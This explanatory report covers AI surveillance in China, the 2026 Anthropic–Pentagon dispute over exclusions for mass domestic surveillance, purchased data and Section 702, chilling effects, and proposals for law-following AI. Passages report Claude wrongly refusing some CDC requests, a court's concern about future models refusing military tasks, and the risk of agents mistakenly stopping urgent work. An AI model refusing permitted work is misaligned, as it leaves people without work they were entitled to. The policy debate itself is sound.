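A local economic boom might cause both protests and purchases, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that the weather predicted. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has no other obvious effect on whether the police buy software. The weather-based estimates were larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. But this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. The true effect is therefore probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.4.

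To find out whether the technology reduces unrest, they measured how strongly protest-friendly weather affected places with different amounts of it:

effect of the weather on unrest ≈ 0.92 − 0.23 × (facial recognition already bought, in standard deviations above average).

Prefectures where police purchases of facial recognition were one standard deviation above average had about a quarter less weather-driven unrest. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

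This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology helps suppress protest. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Police also chose where to adopt the technology, and the places that bought most may have tightened control in other ways. The researchers found no sign that police hiring or local leaders' career ambitions explained the result. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

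The suppliers benefited too. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of them were for commercial customers. Part of the increase may reflect the kind of company that wins such contracts. The advantage over companies whose first contract came from another public body in similar places was still almost ten products, but it fell to four and was no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that adjusted for company and contract size. The figures also count registered releases, most of which were probably modest improvements. Still, the results contradict the common view that repression necessarily holds back innovation.

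### Where the technology goes

Companies with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That is a large effect because very few of the companies exported.

In a follow-up study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. The researchers did not find this pattern in American AI exports. In *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, Schneier (2025) quotes a description of China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. The deal counts support this, but they come mostly from news reports and company announcements and give a small trial the same weight as a system for a capital city.

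Democracies buy such technology too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance to 63 countries and American companies to 32. He also found that about half of advanced democracies used some form of AI surveillance. A purchase alone therefore doesn't show that a government plans to suppress dissent.

In September 2025 the research group InterSecLab and several partners analysed more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells tools for monitoring and blocking internet traffic. The documents identify Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers. They concern internet control rather than cameras, but they record what the company installed, which press releases rarely do.

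Chinese companies have also tried to influence international standards. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many developing countries adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a company that helps write them may find it easier to sell its products there.

### Language models in censorship and policing

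Older censorship software mostly searched for forbidden words, so people evaded it with puns and pictures. Language models can recognise a post's meaning. In 2025 a researcher found an unsecured database with about 133,000 examples for a model that detects sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police. The database shows that somebody in China was building such a tool, but not who was using it.

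The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, collected broader evidence for *The Party's AI* (2025). Researchers showed politically sensitive pictures to language models. They found that Chinese models censor images as well as text, according to the Human Rights Foundation, which supported the research. ASPI argues that AI is turning China's system of control into "a precision instrument for managing its population".

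Chinese officials have long dismissed ASPI as biased because Western governments and arms companies help fund it. That funding is a reason to check ASPI's work, and others can repeat its tests because anyone can download the models. Its claims about police, courts and prisons are harder to verify, since outsiders depend heavily on tender documents and companies' advertising. The word "precision" also deserves some doubt, because Chinese officials used it about Xinjiang, where their own staff were filling quotas and inventing answers.

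In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built it, but the request suggests that some officials want to extend the methods used in Xinjiang. The analyst Bill Bishop, quoted in Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025), thinks China's leaders now treat AI partly as a means of social control.

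In The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, ASPI criticizes the usual definition of AI safety for leaving out abuse by governments. This criticism also fairly applies to most of the tests AI companies now use. A model could refuse to help with weapons and resist every attempt to misuse it, but still sort citizens' complaints for the police as its owner intended.

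### The 2025 rules on facial recognition

China's rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. They require a specific purpose and a real need for collecting facial data. Businesses generally may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work, and nobody may install the technology in hotel rooms, toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that stores facial data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

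These rules respond to public anger about companies' use of face scans. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had started requiring face scans from season-ticket holders, and the courts ordered it to delete his data. The new rules give other customers a clearer basis for refusing such scans.

The rules restrict the police much less, although they contain no general exemption for the police and China's privacy law also covers state bodies. Facial recognition cameras are allowed in public places where they are necessary for public security, which is the police's responsibility. The privacy law also lets state bodies avoid informing people if doing so would interfere with official duties. The Ministry of Public Security helped write the rules and helps enforce them, and no independent court or regulator has to approve a police watchlist.

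A 2023 draft would have restricted facial recognition that analyses people's ethnicity or religion, except for national and public security. The final version omits that article. Even the draft would have let Xinjiang's police continue this analysis, because the government describes everything they do there as a matter of security.

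## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who limits domestic surveillance by AI

Anthropic sells its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. When it refused, the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

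### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two exclusions.

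Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if used for domestic surveillance. The company also argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions. It could not see what officials asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. An official could have broken the contract without the company noticing.

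On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as dangerous and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

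### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
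| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First order | 26 March: the judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Latest step | The government's appeal against the March order was still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

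In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a fair hearing first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned of possible "backdoors". Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also struck down the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

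Under the other law, appeal judges Katsas and Rao held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, but it trains every new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones, so the next Claude might refuse a military task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations "deeply sobering". The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

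This worry has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to that use.

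But every AI company trains its own new versions, so the majority's reasoning seems to apply to any supplier that openly keeps a restriction the Pentagon dislikes. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

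Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

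### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. After public criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change to the contract so that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals", according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). The wording OpenAI published rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including tracking that uses data bought from companies.

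Caitlin Kalinowski, a manager in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the deal, which she thought the company had announced before defining its safeguards. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge. The word "deliberate" leaves room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of other searches. Still, OpenAI obtained a limit much like one of those for which Anthropic had been called a danger to national security, which makes it harder to believe that the restriction itself was the problem.

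### How lawful purchases could become mass surveillance

The argument for the surveillance exclusion is that AI could let an agency watch the whole population through a series of steps that are each legal. Agencies can buy personal data without a warrant, but they have never had enough analysts to examine most of it, whereas AI can examine all of it.

Two Pentagon agencies have acknowledged buying commercially available personal data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of a customer's movements. Government lawyers argue that this ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data on this basis, and the National Security Agency (NSA) later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet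 use. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases, and they are hard to challenge because people rarely know that an agency has bought their data. In 2013 the Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it affected them.

A shortage of analysts has only partly limited the use of this data. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which covers what they say. Computers could sort location records long before language models existed, and fairly simple rules were enough to flag thousands of people in Xinjiang. Understanding conversations took far more work. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and the same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million.

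Internal rules have also limited the use of bought data. The Defense Intelligence Agency said its staff had received permission to search Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years. But in 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they used bought location data. One employee had used the data to track co-workers.

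AI could greatly lower the cost of domestic surveillance, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to read one person's records for a year. Reading the records of 260 million American adults would take about 145,000 analysts working full-time for a year. If a language model needed ten cents' worth of computing per person, it could do the same work for $26 million. The model would also make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one adult in 1,000, about 260,000 innocent people would come under suspicion.

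The known federal uses of AI surveillance are narrower than mass domestic surveillance. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security uses digital tools to check the social media posts of visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". Contractors advertise that their AI can scan and summarise millions of posts. Immigration authorities have paid the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system that combines records on people they may deport. These examples show that agencies have the means and are willing to use them on foreigners, but they do not show that the Pentagon is monitoring Americans in bulk.

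The law is least settled on the last step, whether many lawful acts can add up to unlawful surveillance. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, five Supreme Court justices suggested that long-term tracking could require a warrant even though anyone could have seen each journey. *Carpenter* partly adopted this reasoning. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records federal agencies can keep of how people use their right to free speech, with an exception for law enforcement. A court might therefore rule that analysing purchased data about everyone is illegal. Until one does, the government's lawyers decide what "all lawful uses" means, usually in secret.

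### Section 702 and the stalled reforms

Agencies also obtain Americans' messages through foreign surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The program had about 292,000 targets in 2024. If a target writes to an American, the government collects that exchange too, and the FBI can later search the collection for the American's name. FBI staff have misused this power, for instance by searching for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police murder of George Floyd. In a decision unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for a US resident's messages in a terrorism case.

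Congress came close to changing both practices in April 2024. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. An amendment requiring a warrant for most searches of Section 702 data failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for only two years, so supporters of a warrant could argue for one again in 2026.

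Oversight that doesn't require a warrant has had some effect. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, after the FBI tightened its rules for searching data already collected under Section 702. No comparable public count exists for searches of purchased data.

### The government's case

One argument for letting agencies use AI on this data is that it may save lives. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence concluded in a report declassified in 2023 that commercial data "clearly provides intelligence value", though they warned that it is sensitive. Officials credit Section 702 with helping to find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri and to stop cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot check most such claims because of secrecy, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, agreed in 2023 that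 the programme as a whole is valuable. Its majority saw much less value in searches for Americans. If a terrorist's phone contains 10,000 messages in several languages, AI could read them in an hour, where analysts might take a month. That could prevent an attack, with little more harm to the privacy of the people who wrote to that phone.

Hegseth's other argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes fighter jets does not choose their targets. If suppliers could each add their own moral rules, a commander might have to check several contracts before acting, and a foreign investor or activist board might one day write rules that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

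This is a good argument against giving a company power over individual operations. Michael based his claim that Anthropic had sought an "approval role" on its leaders' suggestion in December 2025 that officials could call to request an exception to an exclusion. Lin found no evidence of any wider demand. A supplier can decline to sell something without controlling what the customer does next, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Cancelling the contract would have been enough to preserve democratic control, and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor went much further.

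Government lawyers made a more technical argument at a hearing in July. They said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware (Huamani (2026), in *Judge*). That is true, but it applies equally to OpenAI's models. These difficulties are a reason to test each new version carefully, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers already did with Claude.

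### Privacy that depends on a company

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court by joining FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the libertarian Cato Institute and others. But it argues that Americans' privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people, whether they run a company or the Pentagon. It wants Congress to restrict surveillance by law.

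The dispute supports the EFF's point. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers before, and could do so again if it needed the money. It had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. When Anthropic kept to its terms, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and turned to other suppliers. Courts can enforce a law against every agency and supplier, but a contract protects the public only while both parties want it to. European law might not help in a similar case, since the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security.

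Still, a company can refuse immediately, while Congress has debated data purchases for years. And if Anthropic had quietly signed instead of refusing, few people would have known that the Pentagon wanted to remove an exclusion for mass surveillance.

### Do people change their behaviour when they feel watched?

Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, argue that AI surveillance will have a chilling effect, meaning that people will avoid lawful speech, reading or protest because they fear the consequences. The best-known evidence, which predates language models, comes from Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He studied traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in June 2013 how much internet data the NSA collected, views of these articles fell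 by about 20 per cent, and a previously rising trend turned downwards. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show a similar fall.

News also drives traffic to articles about terrorism, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and page views do not show why people stayed away. Elizabeth Stoycheff studied motives more directly in an experiment with 255 people, *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among people who considered such monitoring justified, those who had been reminded were less willing to voice an opinion they thought unpopular. The reminder had much less effect on people who considered monitoring unjustified.

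Together, the studies make it likely that people say and read less when they know about surveillance. But both measured small online acts over short periods, and neither tested surveillance by AI. People who expect software to read every message might become far more cautious, or they might get used to it. Secret surveillance may not change anyone's behavior until a leak reveals it, and then it could affect millions of people at once.

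### AI that refuses illegal orders

Some safety proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's, would require proof that people can control the most capable AI. That would not prevent the abuses discussed here, because an AI system that provably obeys its operator also obeys an operator who breaks the law. If an official told it to list an opposition party's donors and find something to charge them with, perfect control would make the abuse more efficient.

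Large abuses of power have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of them have refused or talked. Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, and civil servants can resign or go to a newspaper. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "AI henchmen", their term for AI agents that serve their principals regardless of the law, would remove this protection.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would have to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The proposal relies on language models' existing ability to read statutes and court decisions and reason about them, whereas earlier writers had imagined translating laws into computer code. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. A government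 might also have to establish that an agent reliably follows the law before using it. An agent asked to open a politician's private email would look for a legal basis, such as a warrant, and refuse if there was none.

The proposal does little about data that governments buy. If the purchase and the analysis are both legal, a law-following agent will do both for data on the entire population. In Xinjiang, such an agent might have helped to detain people under the regulations there. The proposal protects people against officials who break good laws, but it depends on legislatures to write those laws.

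Someone must also decide what the law means when lawyers disagree. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos approving interrogation methods widely regarded as torture. An agent that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted those memos. If it followed its own reading of the law, its developer would in effect have chosen a legal interpretation for the government, and Hegseth could fairly repeat his complaint about unelected executives. Having the agent refuse only clear violations reduces this problem, but officials would still decide the disputed cases, including most of those about surveillance.

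Even a clear rule is useful only if the agent can identify the larger operation it is part of. An official could ask one agent to collect addresses, another to match them with a list of protesters and a third to plan police visits, and each task might look innocent on its own. An agency with full access to a model could also retrain it to stop refusing. To prevent that, outsiders would have to inspect government systems, which would raise the same problems of secrecy and access as auditing AI companies. Mistaken refusals are also a risk, since an agent that wrongly stopped work during a missile attack could cause deaths.

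A law-following agent would be more useful if searches of bought data required a warrant. The agent would then only have to check whether a judge had approved the search, which is much easier than deciding whether the search is reasonable.
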